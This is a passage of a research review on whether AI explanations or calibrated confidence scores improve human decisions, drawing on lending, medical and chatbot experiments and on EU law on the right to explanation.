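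These results call for caution. On the logic questions, the probabilities came from ChatGPT-5, which often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so the explanations were compared with a badly calibrated cue. On the puzzles, the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialised network, so the two groups differed in the model that helped them as well as the kind of help they received. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy and for the correction of errors on the logic questions, and at least one of these may be a copying mistake. They say they can't tell whether the task, the model or the explanations caused the difference in results between the two tasks.

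The explanations that worked best were written arguments for an answer, which are mostly about the question, not about what the network computed. A student can check an argument for answer C against the passage even if the model reached C another way. Such an argument is closer to a cue than to a process explanation. The result is therefore good evidence that arguments can help people decide, but weak evidence that insight into a model can. The same kind of help did little on the visual puzzles, perhaps because students had to translate sentences about shapes back into shapes.

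### Loans, job applicants and meals

Cau and Spano's experiment is the closest to the lender's problem. They recruited 288 people and gave one group no AI. A second group saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy on test data. Four more groups saw all of this plus one type of explanation each: three similar past applicants, a chart of Shapley values, a rule, or three counterfactuals. Everyone practised on eight loans with feedback, then decided eight more without feedback for a bonus of 12 pence per correct answer.

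Because they were running several tests, Cau and Spano set a strict significance threshold of p = 0.01 in advance. No explanation met it for accuracy (p = 0.035 for Shapley values and 0.015 for counterfactuals). They nevertheless state in the abstract that counterfactuals improved overall accuracy. They based this claim on an analysis they added after seeing the results, which also suggests that counterfactuals helped less when the AI was right. The improvement would be interesting if a new experiment confirmed it, because participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than Shapley values.

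The confidence score had a much clearer effect on behaviour. High confidence multiplied the odds that people followed the AI by about 3.4, and they found those decisions easier. But on these eight loans, the AI was right less often when its confidence was high, on two of the four high-confidence loans and three of the four low-confidence ones. The stated accuracy of 83% was also misleading, since the AI got only five of the eight right. Cau and Spano chose the cases this way to see whether people would rely on the AI too much. The design suits that purpose, but the experiment therefore compares misleading cues with the same misleading cues plus an explanation. An officer with calibrated scores might need the explanation less.

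A second paper, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), reanalysed some of these data together with an experiment on screening job applicants. All 242 people saw a confidence level and an explanation. Some were given scores for the features of the single case, and others a rule or a summary of how the model behaves. The table shows the chance of a right decision when the AI was right, calculated from the paper's coefficients.

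| | Rule or summary | Scores for the single case |
|---|---|---|
| Low AI confidence | 49% | 59% |
| High AI confidence | 73% | 81% |

The AI's apparent confidence influenced people more than the choice of explanation did. But when the AI is right, deciding correctly means agreeing with it, so people who agreed with anything that looked confident would produce the same pattern. The study also had no group without explanations. It therefore shows what influences people, but not whether that influence helps them.

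Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested six kinds of help for people planning diabetes meals with an AI: text explanations, visual explanations that marked what the AI had looked at, confidence levels for the AI and the participant, a request to state one's own confidence and guess the AI's, questions from the AI meant to provoke thought, and a running chart of the participant's and the AI's past performance. The 108 participants were split into groups of 18, one for each kind of help. They answered each of 20 questions three times, first alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with the suggestion and their group's kind of help.

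People who were shown confidence levels became more accurate (p = 0.004). The results for the other kinds of help are harder to interpret because the paper contradicts itself. Its abstract says text explanations significantly improved accuracy, but its results section reports a significant gain for visual explanations (p = 0.018). The abstract also counts the performance chart as a significant improvement, though its p-value was 0.092. Each of these tests compares one group with its own earlier answers, so a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another don't establish that the first kind of help is better. With 18 people in each group, the two gains could be nearly the same size.

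On questions where the AI was wrong, participants in the study had got 203 answers right on their own, but they changed 94 of those to wrong answers after seeing the AI's suggestion. On questions where the AI was right, they corrected 200 of the 481 answers they had got wrong. Any cue or explanation has to reduce the harmful changes without losing the corrections.

### Explanations that raise confidence but not accuracy

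Before their two larger experiments, Cohen and colleagues ran a small one to separate the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. Twenty-seven students first solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that affected the AI's score. At each step they could change their answer and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

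| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved students' accuracy without raising their confidence. The explanation raised their confidence by 0.2, a small but statistically significant amount, with no measured effect on accuracy, though 27 students are too few to rule out a modest one. Even so, a loan officer who feels surer is likely to check less. In the same experiment, students with the lowest initial confidence switched to a conflicting AI answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those with the highest. Confidence that doesn't come from better evidence could therefore make people resist a correction they need.

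In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility and usefulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent, and useful if it helps them do what they set out to do. Surveys that ask users whether an explanation was clear or made them trust the system measure only plausibility. Cau and Spano's participants generally ranked the explanation as more important to their decisions than the AI's prediction, confidence or accuracy, although it was the AI's confidence that demonstrably changed what they did.

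The same thing happens with chatbots. In an experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), 308 people used a chatbot to answer factual questions. They relied on its answers more when it added an explanation, meaning details in support of the answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. Links to sources and inconsistencies within the explanation both reduced reliance on wrong answers. An explanation can therefore help by being visibly flawed. If a chatbot says a tax return is due in January and then mentions an October deadline, the reader has a reason to look the date up. A model that repeated the wrong month consistently would be more dangerous, and so would one trained to tidy up its explanations without improving its answers.

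### Showing both

A lender can use both confidence scores and explanations. Papantonis and Belle argue that the two serve different purposes, since a score helps an officer decide how far to rely on a prediction, and an explanation helps her understand the model. They asked 112 people to predict whether someone earned more than 100,000 dollars a year, with different combinations of help. Participants first gave their own prediction and their confidence in it. Papantonis and Belle chose the cases so that all four combinations of high and low confidence, the person's and the model's, came up equally often.

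Papantonis and Belle report that confidence scores were enough to improve accuracy. Adding explanations improved people's understanding of the model, both self-reported and tested. This supports showing both if someone needs to understand the model. An officer who has to report that it is treating the self-employed oddly needs that understanding, and so does her manager, but an officer who only has to get today's decisions right may not. Explanations also take time to read, which accuracy figures don't measure.

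A more ambitious design explains the confidence score itself. From a score of 0.70, the officer can see that the prediction is uncertain, but not why. In the loan example, an explanation of the uncertainty might show that the applicant's missed payment counts heavily towards default while ten years in the same job count against it. The officer could then ring the employer, or find out whether the missed payment was a bank's mistake. Sun's thesis includes a method, developed with Greta Warren and other colleagues, for explaining the sources of a language model's uncertainty when it checks facts. It also includes a separate user study of how evidence and explanations help people check the model's verdicts.

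An explanation of uncertainty is a process explanation, so it may be unfaithful. Any error in the score also carries over into the explanation. If a model is confident but wrong, there is no uncertainty to explain. ChatGPT-5 made confident mistakes of this kind on the logic questions, where students could find flaws in the written argument but the probabilities didn't help them spot the errors.

Another combination uses the cue to choose whether the AI or the person makes the decision. Cohen and colleagues applied a rule of this kind to the answers of students who had seen probabilities for the visual puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the student's. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. This figure was calculated from existing answers, not tested with new people, and the rule needs a cue that separates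 right predictions from wrong ones. But the result suggests that some of the loss in these experiments comes from asking people to overrule the AI on cases where they have little to add. If a lender used such a rule, applicants might object to refusals that no loan officer had considered.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Most of these experiments are too small for the effects they are looking for. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, an experiment needs roughly

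people per group = 15.7 / (standardised difference)²

With 20 people per group, as in Cohen and colleagues' larger experiments, the difference would have to be about 0.9, and with the 50 per group that Alufaisan and colleagues had, about 0.56. Detecting Haag's 0.09 would take more than 1,900 people per group. We can therefore learn very little from a finding of "no significant difference" between explanations and cues with 20 people per group, and a significant difference is quite likely to overstate the effect.

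The choice of cases can also decide the winner. Overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right:

accuracy = q × (agreement when AI is right) + (1 − q) × (correction when AI is wrong)

where q is the AI's accuracy. On the visual puzzles, q was 0.6, and students with probabilities came out ahead of those with written explanations, by 60.5% to 57.0%. If students had behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, the order would have reversed, with 72.0% for probabilities and 77.4% for explanations. The two are equal when q is about 0.72. Neither difference between the groups was significant to begin with, and people would probably behave differently with a better AI, so this is not a prediction. But Cohen and colleagues set q at 0.6, Cau and Spano at 0.625 and Papantonis and Belle at 0.75, all below the accuracy of many systems that people actually use. Experiments with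 a weak AI reward people for doubting it. A lender's network that is usually right would reward them for following it.

The tasks are artificial in other ways. Cau and Spano's participants rated their experience of approving loans at 1.8 out of 5. They couldn't telephone anyone or ask for another document, so they couldn't act on an explanation that would have given a real loan officer a good question to ask. Nobody lost a house or a job if they were wrong. They also made only eight decisions that counted, whereas an officer makes thousands and gradually learns how the network tends to behave.

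A better experiment would show one network's predictions to four groups. The first would see only the predictions, the second would also see a confidence score, the third an explanation, and the fourth both. The researchers would first confirm that the scores were calibrated on the kind of case in the experiment and that the explanations were faithful, for example by using counterfactuals as explanations and running each one through the network. Otherwise a poor result might only reflect an inaccurate score or explanation. The mix of right and wrong predictions would match what officers see at work. A fifth group would work without AI, so that the researchers could tell whether officers in any of the other groups made better decisions than both unaided officers and the network alone.

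Comparing the two groups that saw explanations with the two that didn't would take about 800 people to detect an effect of 0.2, or a little over two percentage points on the scale of Alufaisan's experiment. The lender most needs to know whether an explanation still helps an officer who already has a good confidence score. Detecting a change of 0.2 in the explanation's benefit due to the score would take about four times as many people, which is probably one reason small experiments keep producing conflicting results on this question. Researchers would also have to repeat the work on several tasks, because the same kinds of help performed so differently on puzzles and on logic.

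Another useful group would be officers who see explanations belonging to other applicants. If they decided as well as the officers with the real explanations, or felt as sure, the content of an explanation would matter less than its presence. A lender could run the experiment on old loans, where it already knows who repaid, though those records leave out everyone it refused.

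## How the best choice varies with the user and the task

The same kind of help can improve decisions on one task and do nothing on another. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is because an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the user check that the AI's answer is right. On this view, how faithfully the explanation describes the AI's reasoning hardly matters for a single decision. A student who reads a sound proof can tell that a theorem is true, even if the AI reached its answer some other way. But a loan officer who knows exactly how the network reached 0.70 still can't tell whether the applicant will default.

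### A maze and a forecast

Fok and Weld's main example is a person deciding whether to believe an AI's answer that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, she must either trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws its path, she can follow the line and see within seconds whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, such as deciding whether the points in a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring can take an extremely long time, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each connection once.

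Even a poor AI is useful if its answers are this easy to check. In another of their examples, two people sort images into 1,000 categories. One is right 80% of the time alone and the other 50%. The AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always reveal whether it is right. Both people accept its right answers and do the other images themselves, so their accuracies become

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82 and 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.55

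Each of them now does better than before, and far better than the AI.

A loan officer can't check an AI's prediction the way someone can check the drawn path, because no list of factors proves that an applicant will default. Even when a task has a definite answer, an explanation may leave out the part that matters. Fok and Weld imagine a film review that praises the special effects at length and then calls the film terrible. If an AI wrongly classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise, a reader who looks only at the highlights will agree. But if someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence in a trusted source saying he was born in Ulm is enough to confirm the answer. Both explanations highlight text, so the type of explanation doesn't determine how useful it is.

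Some explanations can expose a bad answer without being able to prove one right. If a network diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think that such warnings seldom improve decisions. AI systems often make mistakes for reasons that look credible, and a diagnosis given for a bad reason may still be right. A doctor who distrusts the diagnosis has to start again from the scan, so she saves no time. Likewise, a path that crosses a wall of the maze doesn't prove that there is no other way through.

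Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from published experiments by whether the explanations allowed checking. In all five where they judged that the explanations did, people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answers and confidence scores had been enough without any explanation. This fits the theory well, but five results is a small number, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known. They also classified written arguments about law-school logic questions as not allowing checking, yet Cohen and colleagues got their best result with arguments of that kind. Whether an argument allows checking probably depends on how good it is and who is reading it.

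### When checking is worth the effort

People who could check an AI's answer may not bother. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) describe this as a choice between relying on the AI, which takes no effort but sometimes gives a wrong answer, and engaging with the task, which takes effort but catches mistakes. People weigh these options, often without being aware of it.

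As an invented example, suppose someone earns a bonus for each right answer, the AI is right 80% of the time, and checking would find and correct every mistake. Then

value of checking = 0.20 × bonus

With a bonus of 50 cents, checking is worth ten cents of effort, and with a bonus of one cent it is worth a fifth of a cent. An explanation can make checking worthwhile by reducing the effort it takes. It can't do this if the task is already easy, or if checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that many earlier experiments had this second problem. To check an AI's estimate of the calories in a photographed meal, for example, people had to judge a list of estimates for the ingredients, which is about as much work as guessing the total.

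They tested the account in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually about 80%. When the AI was wrong, the path in its explanation went through a wall. In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, people who saw the path highlighted accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, the highlighted path reduced overreliance, and an additional analysis found that it also raised accuracy.

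The form of the explanation also mattered. When the AI gave its path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people overrelied on it more than when it drew the same path, and no less than when it gave no explanation. When the drawn path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. On hard mazes, people also overrelied on the AI less when a right answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

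The last experiment measured how much people valued explanations by how many credits they would give up for them. Participants chose between a maze with only the AI's answer, which earned 100 credits, and one that also had an explanation, which earned 50. The second amount then rose or fell after each choice, moving towards the point where the participant had no preference between the two. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

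Vasconcelos and colleagues also expected *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking, to affect how much explanations helped. It made no clear difference in the hardest mazes. In medium ones, explanations seemed to make less difference for people who enjoy hard thinking, perhaps because they check the AI's answers anyway, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

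The experiments are good evidence that people take the effort of checking into account. They are weaker evidence about explanations in general, because the mazes were built so that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, such as a path through a wall. Shapley values for a loan decision contain nothing comparable. The account also implies that sensible people would rarely check a very accurate AI, and so would miss most of its few mistakes. If the AI is right 99% of the time, checking a 50-cent maze is worth only half a cent on average.

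### What different users ask

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, recommend starting with the question a user wants answered. They interviewed 20 designers who worked on AI products at IBM and collected 170 questions that users had asked or might ask. Designers often ranked "why did it give this result?" at the top. Users tend to ask it when a result surprises them, and then they usually mean "why not the result I expected?" Lists of important features don't answer that question well. The designers mentioned only three questions about what would happen if the input changed.

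The designers repeatedly ranked questions about the system's performance at the bottom, and several dismissed confidence scores because users didn't know what to do with them. This conflicts with the experiments in which confidence scores changed people's decisions more than explanations did. But the designers were reporting what users ask for, which may not be what improves users' decisions, and users are unlikely to ask for a tool they have never seen, such as one that tests changed inputs. The designers also all worked for one company, before today's chatbots existed.

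The designers' examples show that a "why" question isn't always about the model. One designer worked on a system that predicts late deliveries. Its users want to know why a delivery will be late because the cause determines what they do next. They can't do anything about a storm, but a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem. A cue could give them the answer, since they are asking about the delivery and not the system's calculations.

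### Developers and auditors

A developer usually wants to know whether a model has a fault that will affect many cases. According to the designers in Liao and colleagues' study, people with a technical background are more likely to ask how the whole model works, and data scientists already debug models by changing inputs and watching the outputs. Fok and Weld limit their theory to single decisions and expect explanations to be more useful for debugging and audits.

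Their idea of checking still helps to explain why. An explanation can't prove that a borrower will default, but it can give a developer a suspicion about the network that she can test. If it suggests that the network relies on postcodes, she can change the postcode on a thousand old applications and run them again. An hour is a long time for an officer with a queue of applicants to spend on one explanation, but it is worthwhile for a developer if it removes a mistake from every later decision. This is why detailed accounts of a network's internals, such as attribution graphs, can be worth a developer's time.

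The main danger is that a developer will act on an explanation without testing it. Explanation methods often disagree, as Krishna and colleagues found, so a developer who trusts her favourite one may repair the wrong thing. The evidence that explanations help developers consists largely of faults that explanations have exposed, such as the newsgroup program's reliance on the word "Posting". These examples show that explanations can reveal serious faults, but not how many of those faults a developer would have found with the much simpler method of breaking down the test results by type of case.

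### Doctors reading scans and heart traces

Doctors know things about the patient that the system doesn't, and they have little time. One designer in Liao and colleagues' study found that doctors disliked explanations of how a system reached its recommendation, because they already knew how to choose a treatment. They preferred to see published papers that matched the patient, with the statements for and against the treatment. Doctors are well placed to judge this kind of cue. Another designer said that doctors cared most about keeping their normal workflow.

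Pointing to part of a scan seems to add little to an AI's prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map made with SmoothGrad. The last gain wasn't statistically significant.

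Explanations that use a specialty's own terms have done somewhat better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists judged 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Detailed explanations designed for dermatology raised their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, by 2.8 percentage points compared with the same kind of AI help without explanations. That is less than one more correct image out of 16 for each doctor, but it would matter across thousands of patients. Fok and Weld's theory would predict a modest gain, because such an explanation gives a dermatologist something to look for in the image, but settling the diagnosis usually takes a laboratory test.

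Explanations can also increase doctors' trust and confidence, as *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reported. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* gives that study's size as 116 clinicians. More trust is only an improvement if doctors can still recognise the AI's mistakes, which some experiments can't test. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, used only cases in which the AI's advice was right, so an explanation that made people agree with any advice would have looked helpful.

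In *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) included mistakes in both the AI's diagnoses and its explanations. They asked 25 residents training in cardiology and 19 specialists to diagnose 20 electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity). A simulated AI diagnosed 70% of the traces correctly, which was better than the doctors' average. A cardiologist wrote its explanations, and 40% of them were wrong or not fully relevant.

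The residents' trust in AI rose significantly during the experiment, while the specialists' trust didn't change significantly. Residents also rated the explanations more highly than specialists did. Both findings could be harmless, since the AI was better than the average reader and the residents had more to learn from it. More worryingly, doctors rated the faulty explanations only slightly lower than the sound ones, and the difference wasn't significant. Doctors who rated the explanations highly changed their diagnoses more often after seeing the AI's output. Most clearly, they corrected more wrong diagnoses. They also tended to change more right diagnoses to wrong ones, but this tendency was weaker and not significant.

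Cabitza and colleagues use the term "white-box paradox" for the danger that a convincing explanation will mislead its reader. Their experiment can't show how much of the residents' extra trust came from the explanations, because every doctor saw them. The AI was also right on the first five cases, which may have made a lasting good impression.

### Ward managers planning shifts

Hospital wards usually plan nurses' shifts weeks ahead, and the planners know things that no forecast includes, such as their colleagues' requests. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a planning system with 12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses. The system suggested six changes to a schedule, such as giving a nurse the day off. In one version, each suggestion came with a short reason, such as reducing overstaffing.

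| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in decisions, from 1 to 7 | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the advice | 19% | 24% |
| Share of viewing time spent on the schedule | 73% | 65% |

The reasons barely affected what participants accepted, although 11 participants found them meaningful and useful. Eye-tracking glasses recorded the viewing times. Rollwagen and colleagues think participants treated the reasons as reassurance and read them instead of checking the suggestions against the schedule. That is plausible, but extra text in one corner of a screen will draw more attention to that corner anyway. The researchers also didn't measure whether participants accepted more bad suggestions.

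The same participants had even more trouble reading a cue about uncertainty. The system forecast how much care the ward's patients would need and how many staff would be absent, and it drew a shaded band around each line that was wider where the forecast was less certain. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1, deducting for days missed or wrongly named. Participants averaged at least 0.94 when naming the days that needed action, but only 0.38 when naming the days with the least uncertain forecast of care. Many looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of its width, even though the screen offered a note on how to read it.

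The bands also lowered participants' confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7. Some loss of confidence is appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but people who misread the band can't have lost confidence on the right days. One participant asked what to do with the uncertainty, and another suggested planning for spare staff on days when absences are hard to predict. A display that simply marked those days and suggested a reserve might work better, though the researchers haven't tested it. The study is small, but it suggests that an accurate cue can fail with experienced professionals who don't normally read statistical charts.

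### People using chatbots

Fok and Weld borrow a list of conditions from research on how groups solve problems. A member who has the right answer can convince the others only if the group shares a way of reasoning about the problem and has enough information to solve it. The others must also know enough to recognise a right answer, and the member who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. A chatbot has plenty of time and can argue fluently about almost anything. The most likely problem is that the user doesn't know enough to recognise a right answer.

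The science and engineering students studied by Cohen and colleagues could follow arguments about logic well enough to reject some bad ones. Someone who has never studied law and asks a chatbot whether a will is valid may find a wrong argument as convincing as a right one. The contradictions and source links that helped people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues would help her more, because noticing a contradiction or opening a link requires little knowledge of the subject.

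The best help for such a user therefore depends on how much of the answer she can check. The chatbot should link to the source passage for a date or quotation, and show the steps for a sum. A legal argument is harder to check, because she can confirm that the law contains the quoted words but not that they apply to her case. She needs to know how reliable the chatbot is on such questions, and may also need the name of someone qualified to answer. The results from Steyvers and colleagues suggest that wording matched to the chatbot's real confidence might help too.

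Asking users which explanation they prefer isn't enough to determine which one is best for them. The review of medical imaging describes a study in which 118 people, most without medical expertise, each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Those who saw counterfactual images reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction than those who saw explanations from LIME or a similar method. These ratings don't measure whether people could tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one.

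### Stakes, time pressure and feedback

If people check when the benefit is large enough, they should check more when more is at stake. The maze experiment with bonuses supports this, but the bonus went to the person who did the checking. In lending, the officer does the checking, while the applicant suffers much of the harm from a wrong refusal. High stakes for applicants would have the same effect on officers only if the lender gave officers time to check or rewarded them for catching mistakes. Professionals also don't all respond to high stakes with caution. In the scheduling study, some participants worried that a wrong forecast could harm patients, while another trusted the system completely.

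Time pressure should have the opposite effect, because each minute of checking is harder to spare. None of the experiments on mazes, heart traces and shift plans varied time pressure, so this is a prediction of the cost-benefit account, not a finding. It suggests giving a hurried user a cue she can act on immediately and saving longer explanations for when she asks.

Designers can also make people think first, for example by making them wait before they see an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overreliance but also made people less willing to follow correct advice. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A lender that let its officers vote on a display might well choose a popular one that leads to worse decisions.

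Feedback raises the question of what counts as appropriate reliance. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the network predicts that both applicants will repay, but only the first does. On the usual definition, an officer who followed the network both times relied on it appropriately for the first applicant and too much for the second, although she had the same information about both. Fok and Weld prefer to judge her strategy, and consider her reliance appropriate if she follows the AI whenever it is more likely than she is to be right, given what she knows at the time.

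An officer can follow such a strategy without any explanation of the network, but she needs a detailed record of its performance. With only an overall accuracy figure, she can decide only whether to follow the network always or never, so the two together can't do better than the better of them alone. If the record shows that the network is rarely wrong when it approves someone, she can accept its approvals quickly and spend her time on the refusals. Similarly, experienced photographers let a camera set the exposure in most scenes but override it in snow, because they know it makes mistakes there.

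How easily users learn this for themselves depends on how soon they see the outcome. Someone who looks up a date given by a chatbot learns at once whether it was right. A dermatologist may have a laboratory result within days, but a loan officer waits months or years. Where outcomes arrive late, the organisation has to collect them and show them to its staff. The scheduling system did this by displaying the previous month's forecasts next to the actual outcomes. With this display, participants found 75% of the days with the most uncertain forecasts of absences, up from 44% without it. But they always used the version without the display first, so practice may explain some of the gain. Their confidence didn't rise significantly.

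### Matching the help to the user and the task

The table shows which approach the evidence favours for some common combinations of user and task. Entries marked "weak" rest on small or indirect studies, or mostly on theory. Even the entries marked "moderate" would benefit from larger experiments with people doing their normal work.

| User and task | Approach the evidence favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
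| Developer or auditor looking for faults in a model | Detailed process explanations, with a direct test of every suspected fault | Moderate that they can reveal faults; weak that they do so better than detailed test results |
| Anyone whose answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as a route | The solution itself, displayed so that mistakes are obvious | Moderate |
| Loan officer predicting an uncertain outcome | Calibrated confidence and a record broken down by type of case; counterfactuals on request | Moderate that feature scores add little; weak for the rest |
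| Specialist reading scans | The AI's finding, with evidence in the specialty's own terms that can be checked in the image | Weak |
| Doctor in training | The same, with an experienced colleague to catch convincing but faulty explanations | Weak |
| Ward manager or other busy planner | A plain statement of which days need action or spare staff, with short reasons available | Weak |
| Chatbot user with a factual question | A link to the passage that supports the answer | Moderate |
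| Chatbot user who can't judge the answer | Wording that matches the chatbot's real confidence, and referral to an expert when much is at stake | Weak |

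## What people affected by a decision are owed

A loan officer wants information that helps her decide well. An applicant she refuses has to live with the decision, and may have a claim to reasons for it even if explanations never make loan officers more accurate.

Reasons can let people contest errors. If the refusal letter mentions a missed payment and the applicant never missed one, she can send her bank statements. A prisoner whose COMPAS score is based on a typing error needs the same chance and has more to lose. Reasons can also show people what to change. An applicant who learns that her debts counted against her can pay some off before applying again. Reasons also help people judge whether the decision was fair. If the network counted her postcode against her, she could object that her neighbours' defaults are no reason to refuse her, even though the data may be correct and she may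 be unable to move.

Each purpose requires different information. To find an error, the applicant needs to see the data the lender used. A counterfactual shows her what to change. To judge fairness, she also needs some idea of how the lender treats other people. The estimate of 0.70 shows her how far she was from the cut-off of 0.50, but it doesn't help with any of these purposes.

### A right to explanation and a reply to it

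The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a moral right to such reasons in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She bases it on "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent your interests and values to the people who make decisions about you, and to pursue them within an institution. People can plan around rules they know in advance, and they can hold an institution to account for a mistake or an injustice if they learn afterwards how it applied those rules. Vredenburgh thinks this ability is important enough to support a right because banks, employers and courts have a lot of power over people who can't easily avoid them.

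She argues for explanations in terms of rules, including what justifies those rules. She doesn't ask for a list of a network's weights, which wouldn't help someone dispute a bank's decision. But a neural network has no readable rules to disclose, so a lender that accepts her argument has a reason to use a readable model, or at least to work out which changes to an application would have led to approval.

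Other philosophers disagree, including Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg, who argue in *No Right to an Explanation* that in most cases there is no such right. One defense of that conclusion is that proven accuracy and a route of appeal can be enough. Suppose the lender publishes independent tests of its network for each group of applicants, lets people correct their data, and has a second officer reconsider any refusal on request. Applicants then have a good deal of protection against errors and unfair treatment without knowing how the network works. Requiring reasons could also harm other people. If it forced a lender with a million applicants to use a model that was one percentage point less accurate, 10,000 more people would get a wrong decision. Some applicants would also use the reasons to game the model, for example by moving a debt into a relative's name for a month.

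This reply works best for errors that a reviewer can find without the applicant's help. If nobody tells an applicant that a missed payment counted against her, she may appeal with proof of a steady job and never mention that the payment belonged to someone with the same name. She also can't learn from accuracy figures or an appeal what to change before she applies again. The reply is more persuasive in medicine, where doctor and patient both want the right diagnosis, than in lending, where the lender's and applicant's interests partly conflict.

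### What European data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that significantly affect them and that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

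A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. The agency sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. In 2019 an Austrian court decided that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had reached the score. The information also seemed to be wrong, because the score she received indicated very good credit.

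The Vienna court that had to enforce the 2019 decision consulted an expert. The expert wanted CK to receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

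The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Its main argument was that people can't properly use their right to contest automated decisions unless they understand the reasons for them. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, but a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

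The judges said that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Austrian court could accept a counterfactual as a sufficient explanation, meaning a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The lender could therefore tell the refused applicant that it would have approved her without the missed payment. The judges didn't say how many such changes a lender must mention, so the letter might still comply if it left out that lower debt would also have led to approval.

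A confidence score alone would not satisfy the ruling, since CK had already received a score along with the remark about equal weights. A list of features might, if it showed in plain words which data the lender had used and how they affected the result. The words "actually applied" suggest that the explanation has to be faithful, unlike the misleading rules that Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote for their bail model. The judges didn't consider post-hoc explanations of this kind, so they left open how close an approximation has to be.

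Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. This procedure works well for a secret points table, which a judge can read, but less well for a neural network, whose weights would mean little to a judge.

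A lender may not escape these duties by having an officer confirm each refusal. In an earlier judgment, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the same court held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. That case concerned an outside agency, but a lender whose officers nearly always follow its own network could face a similar argument.

### The AI Act and its new dates

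The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for a lender to interpret their output and use it properly, and to supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and limitations. Article 86 gives the people affected a right to an explanation. According to the online guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation using the system, not its developer, must give them clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

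Article 86 covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output, so it could help an applicant whose case falls outside the GDPR because an officer actually considered it. A confidence score would hardly explain a decision's main elements. A counterfactual would help explain why the network's output was unfavourable, but not what the officer did with that output. The safest explanation would probably be a short list of the features that mattered, with a sentence on how the officer used the output.

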